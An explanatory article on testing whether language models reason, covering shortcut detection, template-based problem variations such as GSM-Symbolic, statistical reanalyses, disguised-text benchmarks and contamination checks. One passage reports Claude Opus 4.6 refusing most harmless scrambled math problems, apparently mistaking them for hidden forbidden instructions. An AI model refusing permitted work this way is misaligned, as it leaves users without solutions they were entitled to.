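# Testing whether language models reason, with targeted evaluations and interpretability methods

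## What it means to ask whether a language model reasons

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible continuation of the words so far. Researchers test such models on problems that people normally solve by reasoning, such as arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. The usual score is final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's last answer is correct. A model can score highly by working the problems through, but also by reproducing answers from its training data or relying on cues that happen to go along with the right answers. To tell these cases apart, researchers change problems in controlled ways or check the steps a model writes down. They also use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, to measure or alter the numbers the model computes on the way to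 an answer.

There is little doubt now that the best models can solve hard mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) described an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but errors on that scale could hardly account for most of the gap. The open question is what this success shows about reasoning.

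### Three routes to the same answer

A much easier problem shows the difficulty. A cook peels all 90 shrimps at 6 a minute, then sautés them 30 at a time, at 10 minutes a batch. How long does the whole job take? Peeling takes 90 ÷ 6 = 15 minutes. There are 90 ÷ 30 = 3 batches, which take 30 minutes, so the answer is 45 minutes. With 120 shrimps, peeling takes 20 minutes and four batches take 40, so the answer is 60 minutes.

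A model could print 45 because it worked out both stages and added them, or because its training data included this problem and its answer. The second case is an example of contamination, which means that test problems, or close copies of them, appear in the text a model learned from.

There is a less obvious route as well. At these particular rates the total is always half the number of shrimps, so long as they fill whole batches, because *n*/6 + 10 × *n*/30 = *n*/2. A model that had seen many problems with the same rates could pick up the halving and ignore peeling and batches altogether. That would be a shortcut, meaning a cue or association that yields right answers on a test without the computation the test is meant to require. (Someone who derives *n*/2 from the two rates has of course done the work. The halving is a shortcut only when it pays no regard to them.)

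| How the model gets its answer | 90 shrimps, 6 peeled a minute | 120 shrimps, 6 peeled a minute | 90 shrimps, 9 peeled a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a stored answer | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Halves the number of shrimps | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Works out both stages | 45 | 60 | 40 |

Changing the number of shrimps from 90 to 120 detects plain recall but not the halving shortcut. Detecting that shortcut requires changing the peeling rate. In general, a set of variations rules out only the shortcuts that give a wrong answer on at least one of them.

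Real cases are also less clear-cut than the table implies. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorization, which is near-exact reproduction of a text seen before, from what they call comprehension, a learned association that survives rewording. Their example of comprehension is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. A model can pick the right option, "populated areas", just by linking the two phrases. A model can gradually shift towards answering this way as it becomes more familiar with a type of problem. They suggest that a model that has seen three grade-school word problems may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may complete the next as a familiar pattern, even though that exact problem is new to it.

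Some early studies reported shortcuts of this sort. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), a survey of work on how models reason, describes an analysis by Dziri and colleagues (2023) of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver must deduce who lives in which house. The models matched patterns, which worked when they had seen similar ones in training but failed on newer or more complex puzzles. All three models are now several generations old, so we can't assume the result holds for current systems.

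### From a prompt to an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) explains that each layer combines a step called self-attention, which lets the model weight the earlier tokens, with a further transformation of each vector. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. If a model works out internally that peeling takes 15 minutes, the 15 has to be somewhere in the activations, though not necessarily in a recognisable form.

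A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes this way before its answer. It works somewhat like scratch paper, because whatever the model has written becomes input to every later pass. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

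The scratch paper matters because a single forward pass performs a fixed number of operations in sequence, set by the number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. Nwadike and colleagues cite Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that if the numbers inside a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) have limited precision, one pass can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. These are functions that can be computed by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is. Recursion and open-ended search are not expected to fit in this class, since the number of steps they need grows with the input. Writing intermediate tokens lifts the restriction. In an idealised setting, a transformer that may write *t*(*n*) tokens on an input of length *n* can simulate *t*(*n*) steps of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

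The limit concerns what happens as inputs grow, but the shrimp problem needs only four operations. The theorem doesn't rule out a model with dozens of layers doing all four in one pass, so answering 45 immediately doesn't show that a model is reciting. The result about scratch paper shows that a chain of thought gives a model room to compute, but not that any trained model uses it that way.

Some experimental models get extra depth without writing out intermediate steps. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes one by Geiping and colleagues that repeats part of its internal processing as many times as the user allows. Given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the "____" were too big, the model at first gave "jars" the higher probability, but after more repetitions "glow sticks" became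 more probable. Nwadike and colleagues doubt that internal repetition is a general remedy, because architectures that run efficiently on modern hardware need some cap on the work done per token, and that cap is often fixed in advance rather than adjusted to the problem.

### What different definitions would count as evidence

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether a model that gets to 45 by working out both stages is *reasoning*. Mondorf and Plank define the word most broadly, as the process of drawing conclusions from available information. Almost any way of solving the shrimp problem from its text would qualify, perhaps even the halving, so the definition excludes little. To separate such cases, they distinguish reasoning performance, or how often the conclusions are right, from reasoning behaviour, or how the system reaches them.

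Nwadike and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which reasoning is a kind of search. The system starts from an input *x* and applies a function *f*₁ to reach a state *s*₁. It then chooses *f*₂ based on *s*₁ and continues until it meets a stopping condition, written *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1. A process with several steps counts as reasoning only if both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps found, as when someone looks for a file rather than follows a recipe.

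Final-answer accuracy is therefore the weakest evidence on their scale, and an unchecked chain of thought is only slightly better. They want to see that the written steps are correct, that changing a step changes the answer, and that the model stops sooner on easy problems than on hard ones. One way to test whether the model's stopping point depends on difficulty is to cap the number of tokens it may write at several limits and plot its accuracy at each.

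The shrimp problem doesn't clearly fit this definition. Once a solver has understood it, the solution is a fixed sequence of four operations, and Nwadike and colleagues grant that a transformer can run a fixed sequence in a single pass. Yet their list of reasoning problems includes one of this type, about the combined length of the fish clinging to a dolphin. The most charitable reading is probably that the solver must search for the right operations. But then a model new to this type of problem would have to search, while a model that had seen thousands like it would not. Whether any benchmark tests reasoning would therefore depend on the model's training data, which outsiders seldom get to see.

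A more radical position is that the word "reasoning" should not be applied to language models at all. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) takes the standard definitions of reasoning to mean thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues that nothing in how a language model is built or trained makes it do that. He describes the model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes a context *x* of limited length and returns a probability distribution κ(· | *x*) over the next token. On this view, outputs that look like reasoning are regularities that the kernel has learned from the training data, and they appear as approximate invariances.

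Højer gives two measures of these. The first uses a rewriting *t* that preserves the logic of a problem *x*, such as turning the shrimps into prawns. The model's distributions for *x* and *t*(*x*) should differ by no more than some small ε. The second is that if *y* follows from *x* by a rule of logic, the model should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Højer denies that small values of ε and δ would count in favour of reasoning, because they would show only that the kernel is stable. He thinks the model lacks a mechanism that enforces logical relations instead of reproducing them where the data happen to contain them.

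Højer seems right that training a network to predict likely text does not ensure that it will be consistent. The kernel argument is weaker, because the description fits too many things. A short program that read the shrimp problem, did the divisions, added the results and printed 45 would also be a Markov kernel, since it would map a context to a distribution over outputs, with all the probability on one of them. The formalism describes the network's inputs and outputs but not how it computes κ, and Højer himself observes that the structure of the kernel is hidden from view. Whether a particular network has acquired a procedure for two-stage problems is therefore an empirical question.

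In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) take the opposite view. They define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that behaviour can be enough for it. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking out loud, use what they have just written, and sometimes correct themselves. For example, a model might write that peeling takes 20 minutes, then recheck the division and change the figure to 15. Kempt and Lavie do not claim that this reasoning is robust, since one wrong step can carry through to the answer and the models lack common sense and any grounding in the world. But they point out that people, too, often rely on routines they do not fully understand.

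Floridi and colleagues look at much the same behaviour and draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that asking a model to think step by step triggers a mode of writing that mimics how people set out their reasoning and that correlates with correct solutions in the training data. Reading transcripts can't settle the disagreement, since both sides can accept every transcript. It would help to know whether the final answer would have been different without the self-corrections, and whether the solution was new. Kempt and Lavie's own definition includes producing new information, which reciting a solution does not do, so even a purely behavioural account of reasoning needs some check on what the model had already seen.

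### Competence and performance

If a model gets the shrimp problem wrong, it may be unable to do such problems, or the error may reflect something about the test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology to such cases. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge.

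Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they drop their toys because of poor motor control, not because they have no idea about gravity. Firestone contrasts this with the case of a chimpanzee named Nim. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, and the reason might have been the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised Nim with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. In both cases, researchers removed the suspected obstacle and tested again, but only Nim's result gives much reason to think that the ability is missing.

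Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models, and restate it so that it does not depend on a notion of knowledge that may fit only people. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets some standard on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe several ways a model can have this capacity and still fail.

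A task may require abilities other than the one being tested. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar, first by asking which of two sentences was better and then by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each sentence ("every child has studied" against "every child have studied"). Models often did better when probabilities were compared, because they did not also have to judge grammar explicitly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model without chat training cannot reply in the format of a test about other people's false beliefs, but may show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings.

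The model may also have too little computation available to solve a problem. The same model can fail when it has to answer immediately but succeed when it can write a chain of thought first. One process may also interfere with another. In small transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), Nanda and colleagues found that a general algorithm had already formed while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

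Success can also mislead. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and Millière and Rathkopf say the same of a model that adds by looking up sums in a giant memorised table, because it cannot do a sum that the table lacks. But they also warn against dismissing a method merely because people do not use it. A model that adds with an unfamiliar algorithm is still competent at addition if the algorithm works in general. By that standard, halving the shrimps is a bad method because it fails when the peeling rate changes, not because people wouldn't use it.

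A determined defender of the claim that language models reason can explain away every failure as an obstacle in the test. A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell such an obstacle from a lack of ability. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human scores on puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores drop, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

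Counting could be part of the ability being tested or a separate obstacle to showing it. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a failure reflects an outside obstacle when its cause lies in parts of the system other than those that produce its successes. That seems a sensible criterion, but behaviour alone will rarely show whether it is met. Giving the model a counting tool and testing it again, much as in the Nim experiment, would provide some of the evidence, but the rest must come from inside the network.

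### Four claims behind the word

The disputes over definitions may never end, but the experiments do not have to wait for them. When people say that a model reasons about a problem like the shrimp one, they usually have one or more of these claims in mind:

1. The model's answers are right. It prints 45, and final-answer accuracy measures how often it does as well on a whole set of problems.
2. The answers stay right under variation. The model prints 60 for 120 shrimps and 40 when the cook peels 9 a minute. Robustness, in this sense, is always relative to a stated set of variations, which researchers often generate from templates with slots for names and numbers.
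3. The written steps are valid, meaning that each follows correctly from the problem and the steps before it. A model can violate this and still be right, for instance by putting peeling at 20 minutes and cooking at 25.
4. Intermediate results inside the model cause the answer. Somewhere in the activations there is a 15 for peeling and a 30 for cooking, and the model's output depends on both.

The claim about causes is the least familiar, and it leads to a fairly precise prediction. We can test it by replacing the activation that supposedly carries the peeling time with the corresponding activation from a run with 120 shrimps, where peeling takes 20 minutes. The cooking time stays at 30. If the model adds the two stages, it should now answer 50, which is the answer to neither problem. It would not get 50 by recalling 45 or by halving 90 or 120.

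Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others. A model can correctly answer a thousand problems that differ only in the number of shrimps by halving that number each time. It can also write flawless steps after it has already settled on an answer internally, so researchers separately test faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Conversely, a model might represent a peeling time and a cooking time internally, use both, and still get the final addition wrong.

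The people above also care about different claims. Kempt and Lavie could support their view with sound written steps and answers that hold up on new problems. Nwadike and colleagues would also require the answer to depend on the steps. Test scores probably wouldn't persuade Højer, though a demonstrated internal procedure comes closest to the mechanism he finds missing.

Testing the claim about causes requires access to a model's activations. Nwadike and colleagues point out that developers of many frontier systems share neither these nor the weights, the learned numbers that define the network. Outside researchers can vary the problems they give such a system and check whatever text it returns, but for internal experiments they need models with public weights, which are often smaller or older than those that set benchmark records.

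## Changing a problem's surface while keeping its logic

The shrimp problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. Researchers have since turned the problem into a template that can produce thousands of versions, to test whether a model's answers stay correct when the details change. A logic-preserving variation changes a problem's names, numbers or wording but keeps the solution procedure the same.

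### How a template works

A symbolic template is a problem in which slots replace some of the words and numbers. It comes with a list of allowed values for each slot, conditions that the values must meet together, and a worked solution written in terms of the slots. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reproduce the one for the shrimp problem:

| Slot | Allowed values | Value in the original |
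|---|---|---|
| Cook's name | Sophia, Claire, Sarah and others | – |
| Food | shrimps, onions, clams and others | shrimps |
| Total to prepare, *n* | 60, 70, 80, … 200 | 90 |
| Number peeled a minute, *r* | 4, 5, 6, … 15 | 6 |
| Batch size, *b* | 20, 25, 30, … 50 | 30 |
| Minutes per batch, *t* | 5, 6, 7, … 20 | 10 |

The conditions are that *r* and *b* both divide *n*. The worked solution follows the same steps as for 90 shrimps and gives *n*/*r* + *t* × *n*/*b* minutes.

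The conditions keep the answer a whole number, as a grade-school problem requires, but they also exclude most combinations. Only 2,096 of the 20,160 ways to choose the four numbers satisfy both conditions. For example, a total of 110 never appears because no allowed batch size divides it.

A template like this is very good at catching the halving shortcut. Half the total is the right answer for only 77 of the 2,096 sets of numbers (under 4%), so a model that halves would fail almost every randomly drawn version.

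### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, built templates of this kind for 100 questions picked at random from the GSM8K test set. They checked automatically that the original values met each template's conditions and gave the original answer, and reviewed ten generated versions of each template by hand. They then filled each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions each.

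The researchers ran 25 models on these sets. Most were open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the rest were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now historical. By their count, 21 of the 25 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions.

Changing only the names left scores close to the original. Changing the numbers lowered them further and made them vary more from set to set, and changing both had the largest effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also concluded more broadly that the models were matching questions to solution steps seen in training rather than reasoning formally.

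Two further tests changed more than the surface. The first added clauses that lengthen the solution. For instance, a question about the price of a phone call gained a second price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Some fall in accuracy is to be expected, since the new problem is harder. The second test added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

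| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem lowered accuracy only slightly, and o1-mini improved. Adding an irrelevant clause caused much larger drops, including more than 65 points for Phi-3-mini.

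In one of these questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. They appear to have taken a shortcut that suits ordinary word problems, where every number has a use and a remark about some of the items often calls for a subtraction. Shi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that irrelevant context could lead models to wrong answers.

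Examples did not cure the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the very same question in front of the model, none of which contained the distracting clause, and the scores of the main models they tried barely moved. (Some models that were weaker on the ordinary questions did improve a lot, which the researchers noted but did not explain.)

Some errors of this kind are less damning than others. In another question, someone buys ten loaves and ten muffins, and the model must say how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation. But the "if" makes little sense unless the donation matters, and a careful person might hesitate too. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on these questions, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from wording. The kiwi example doesn't have this ambiguity, though,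 and the drops are much too large to be due to chance.

### How much of a small drop is noise

A drop of four or five points on a 100-question test could be due to chance, because a score only estimates how often a model would be right on questions of that kind. If the true rate is *p* and the *n* questions are independent draws, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 90% accuracy on 100 questions, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points.

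Some of the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found remarkable is ordinary. They pointed out that Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst test sets were more than 12 points apart. Its scores had a standard deviation of 2.99 points, and in 50 draws from a bell curve the highest and lowest usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which here is 13 points. At this model's average of 79.1%, the formula above predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points for sets of 100 independent questions. The model's scores varied less than that because every set uses the same 100 templates, and a template the model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to the variation.

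Their test of the drop itself had a more serious problem. They compared the 50 new scores with the original score using a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as an exact value. Gemma2-9B's 50 scores have a standard deviation of 2.99 points, so their average has a standard error of only 2.99/√50 = 0.42 points, and the fall from 87.0 to 79.1 is almost 19 standard errors. But the original score also comes from a single set of 100 questions, and there is no reason to think it is less subject to luck than the score on any other set. The gap is 2.6 standard deviations of the individual set scores for Gemma2-9B, 1.7 for Phi-3.5-mini, and close to zero for GPT-4o.

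In 2025, Ivanova and colleagues objected that a two-sample test would be more suitable and that the results were not significant under it. Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed that this follows from their critics' assumptions but rejected those assumptions. In their view, people should get every version of a question right if they understand it and every version wrong if they don't, so the score should hardly vary.

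That is a reasonable description of a perfect reasoner, and the models clearly did not fit it. But this shows that they are unreliable, which is a different claim from the one about the drop. A model that solves a template on 40 draws out of 50 is unreliable on that template whether or not it solved the original. To show that it did better on the original *because* it was the original, researchers need to compare its results on the original and on the draws in a way that allows for luck.

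### Why paired analysis matters

Because each new question has a counterpart among the originals, researchers can compare the two sets question by question as well as in total. Suppose a model gets 90 of the 100 originals right but only 82 of their variations, with one variation per template. If the two sets were unrelated, this 8-point difference would have a standard error of 4.9 points and could well be due to chance.

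A drop from 90 correct answers to 82 can come from different changes on individual questions. Suppose eight answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way. If flips in either direction were equally likely, all eight would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁸). If instead 16 went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would happen about 15% of the time by chance. Only the paired results can distinguish a model that does worse when the surface changes from one that is erratic on a couple of dozen questions.

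Pairing also prevents the opposite mistake of understating the standard error. With 50 variations on each of 100 templates there are 5,000 new answers, but they aren't 5,000 independent observations, because 50 versions of the shrimp problem mostly measure performance on the shrimp problem. If the 100 templates happen to be unusual, generating more versions of each won't correct for that.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied a method that takes care of both points. They reran 20 of the open models on the same questions and fitted a mixed model to each one's answers:

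log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + *u*ⱼ

Here "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a generated one, and *u*ⱼ adjusts for the difficulty of template *j*. The coefficient β₁ measures what changes when the same template appears with new details. Repeating the fit 2,000 times, each time with whole templates drawn at random with replacement, showed how uncertain β₁ was.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change at the usual 5% level. Since 20 tests at that level would produce one false alarm on average, Długosz and colleagues also corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the change remained significant only for Microsoft's phi-2, which fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

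In the results published by Mirzadeh and colleagues, five pairs of models, each a base model and its version tuned to follow instructions, have identical scores on the new questions, and their spreads also match to the last decimal place. When Długosz and colleagues reran the tests, they got very different scores within some of these pairs. For example, Llama-3-8B scored 47.4% and its tuned version scored 69.9%, while the original table gives 74.6% for both. The original table probably reports one set of results twice, in which case it covers fewer than 25 separate models.

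Still, a drop that isn't statistically significant may be real. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new questions, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. Tuned Llama-3-8B lost 7 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a large fall in its odds of a correct answer to a very slight rise. With only 100 templates, the benchmark is too small to show whether most individual models got worse. The 19 drops also aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same questions. If the new questions were slightly harder than the originals, all the models would tend to score a little lower.

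### Larger numbers in the new questions

The new questions probably were harder. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that those in the new set tend to be larger. The two cumulative distributions differ by up to 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers in their questions but judged that the range had not grown much.

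To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, which gives a rough count of its digits. The original shrimp problem, whose numbers are 90, 6, 30 and 10, scores 5.2. A version with 180 shrimps, 15 peeled a minute, and batches of 45 that take 20 minutes scores 6.4, though its solution has the same steps. When they included this sum in the mixed model, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models.

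They then prompted the eight models to write short Python programs, which an ordinary interpreter ran. The models still had to decide what to calculate, but the interpreter did the arithmetic. Phi-2, which had shown the clearest drop in the study, losing 20 points when it did its own arithmetic, now scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. So it could apparently set up the new problems as well as the old ones, but could not calculate reliably with larger numbers.

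Arithmetic errors don't explain the whole drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in the answers of a tuned Gemma2-9B and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. Over a solution with four independent calculations, that difference would lower the score by only about 2 points. In the rerun, Gemma-2-9B (the base model) and Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, still showed a significant drop after the adjustment for large numbers, but not when the worked examples in the prompt had different wording. Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign of learned patterns, but acknowledge that it could also be sensitivity to format, which can be severe. Rewording the examples cut Llama-3-8B's score on the *original* questions from 55% to 21%, a far greater loss than new names and numbers caused, and many of its answers were empty.

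### Searching for the hardest versions

Random draws may miss the versions that are hardest for a model. If a model fails on 2% of the shrimp template's versions, 50 draws will contain one failure on average, but more than a third of the time they will contain none. Mondorf and colleagues propose logic-preserving difficulty scaling, which deliberately searches for the hardest versions.

It needs a measure of difficulty, and the one they prefer comes from the model's activations. For a given template, they collect 200 responses in which the model answered correctly. They take the activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and average them over all the tokens of a response, so that each response becomes a single vector. The 200 vectors have a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. A new response with average vector **H**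 then gets the score

MD = (**H** − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**H** − μ).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If **H** were a single number, the score would be (*H* − μ)²/σ². A deviation of 2 would then score 4 if correct responses typically vary by 1, but 0.04 if they vary by 10. A high score therefore means that the response differs from correct ones in ways that they rarely differ from each other.

With Llama-3.1-8B, this distance separated wrong answers from right ones fairly well. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.80 on the GSM-Symbolic templates, 0.78 on engineering problems and 0.74 on financial ones. A much simpler measure, the number of tokens one would have to edit to turn the response into the nearest correct one, reached 0.70 to 0.78, so the activations add only a little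 to what is visible in the text. Both measures can be computed only after the model has answered the problem.

The search then goes through the template one slot at a time:

1. Start from the original problem, or a random version, and compute its distance.
2. Generate neighbours by changing a single slot, such as onions for shrimps or batches of 45 for batches of 30. Discard any that break the divisibility conditions, and mix in some random versions from elsewhere in the template.
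3. Rank these candidates by a cheap score based only on the problem's text.
4. Take 60% of a small batch from the top of the ranking and the rest at random, run the model on each, and compute the distance of its response.
5. Keep the 16 versions with the greatest distances and repeat from step 2, for 15 rounds.

After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B typically got none of the 16 surviving versions right. However, a search that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the oddest responses would collect failures even if they were scattered at random. The results on all the versions tried during the search are better evidence. On these, Llama-3.2-3B scored 17.6% below its result on the original problems, compared with 9.7% below on an equal number of random versions. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 9.0% below, compared with 2.2% on random versions. Across the study, the drop was up to five times as large as with random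 sampling. Failures must therefore cluster, meaning that versions similar to a hard one tend to be hard as well.

The models in this study all date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Their losses under the search varied widely, and Llama-3.1-70B lost only 2.3%. The search may also drift towards larger numbers, because nothing in the method prevents it. In the transcripts that Mondorf and colleagues examined, responses at moderate distances mostly contained small arithmetic errors, while those at large distances often went wrong completely. The results therefore show that hard versions exist and are easy to find, but they overstate how often a user would encounter one.

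### Disguising the text

Changing the numbers in a problem risks changing the arithmetic. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing only the text and leaving the mathematics alone. It applies 13 fixed transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Some are mild, such as inserting "not not" before adjectives or swapping words for their opposites and supplying a glossary. Others reverse the order of the words, interleave two problems letter by letter, or write the text into a grid that must be read alternately up and down the columns. Where a transformation needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule.

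They tested eight models, including several from early 2026. The best were largely resilient, with GPT-5.4 losing 3% on average across the transformations and Gemini 3.1 Pro losing 8%. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% on average. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B did worst, and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Mild rewording had little effect on any of the models. The losses came from scrambling the order of the text and especially from splitting words into separate characters, which sometimes reduced Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 to 0% accuracy.

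Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost as much as the weakest open model, but its loss came from refusing most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat the scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. Their scoring counts a refusal as wrong, which is appropriate for measuring how often a user gets a solution, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

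Even without refusals, these scores depend on two abilities, because the model has to decode the problem before it can solve it. Models read tokens rather than letters, so following single characters around a grid is awkward for them for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows and 65% when it snaked down the columns, though the problems were identical. Decoding also uses tokens, and any response that hit the 32,000-token limit counted as a failure. Millière and Rathkopf warn about this kind of outside obstacle. It would help to score the decoded text separately, and then measure accuracy only on the problems the model had decoded correctly.

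Golikov and colleagues instead gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on it than when they were given it alone. The drop can't be due to decoding, because the problems weren't scrambled. A long stretch of earlier work in the context seems to hurt performance by itself, although the experiment doesn't establish how.

The resilience of GPT-5.4 and Gemini on this benchmark shows that they don't depend on a problem's familiar appearance, but it doesn't rule out recall. Every transformation is reversible and leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that decodes the text correctly recovers the original AIME problem and could then recite a memorised answer.

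### What a drop licenses, and what its absence licenses

A drop that survives a paired analysis shows that a model is less reliable on the new versions than on the originals. It does not show that the model was reciting the originals, and the remaining score is often high enough to be evidence against that. Gemma2-9B's published score fell to 79.1% on new versions of GSM8K problems. Because the new versions have different answers, the model could not have scored 79.1% by recalling stored ones. It must have used some more general ability, whether that is a procedure that sometimes fails or a pattern that usually works. To find out why the model got the other problems wrong, researchers have to remove one possible cause at a time, as Długosz and colleagues did when they gave phi-2 a Python interpreter.

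When accuracy does not drop, the conclusion covers only the versions tested. Suppose a model solves all 50 randomly chosen versions of the shrimp problem. At 95% confidence, its failure rate on the template could still be as high as 5.8%, or about 120 of the 2,096 sets of numbers.

The template also cannot reveal errors that occur only in cases its conditions exclude. Suppose the cook has 100 shrimps and sautés 30 at a time. She needs four batches, which take 40 minutes at 10 minutes each. A model that simply divides 100 by 30 would get 3⅓ batches and about 33 minutes. It would make this mistake whenever a batch was partly full but still score 100% on the template, because the divisibility conditions allow only full batches.

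## Separating reasoning from recall

Changing the names and numbers in a problem, as GSM-Symbolic does, rules out a stored answer, but the type of problem is still very familiar. Researchers have therefore tried to remove more of what a model could remember, though each method still leaves something familiar.

| Design | What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Problems written after training | The problem and its answer | The rules of the subject, and often the method |
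| Familiar tasks with changed rules | One rule, such as the number base | The general procedure |
| Documents with replaced facts | Names, dates and figures | The structure of the text and the steps to the answer |

### Problems written after training

A model can't have memorised a problem written after it was trained. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of each contest. Each model attempted every problem four times, and the results were averaged.

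The new contests also let them detect contamination in an old one. They compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which had long been online, with their scores on AIME 2025. Because one year's problems may be harder than another's, they used human results to adjust for difficulty, treating a 2024 score and a 2025 score as equivalent if both put a person at the same percentile. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than expected from their 2025 scores, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest.

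Contamination is by far the most likely explanation for a 40-point excess. The smaller excesses are weaker evidence about any single model, because each AIME set has only 30 problems. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two such scores can have a standard error of about 10 points. The models also all answered the same problems, and the human percentiles adjust only for how difficult people find them.

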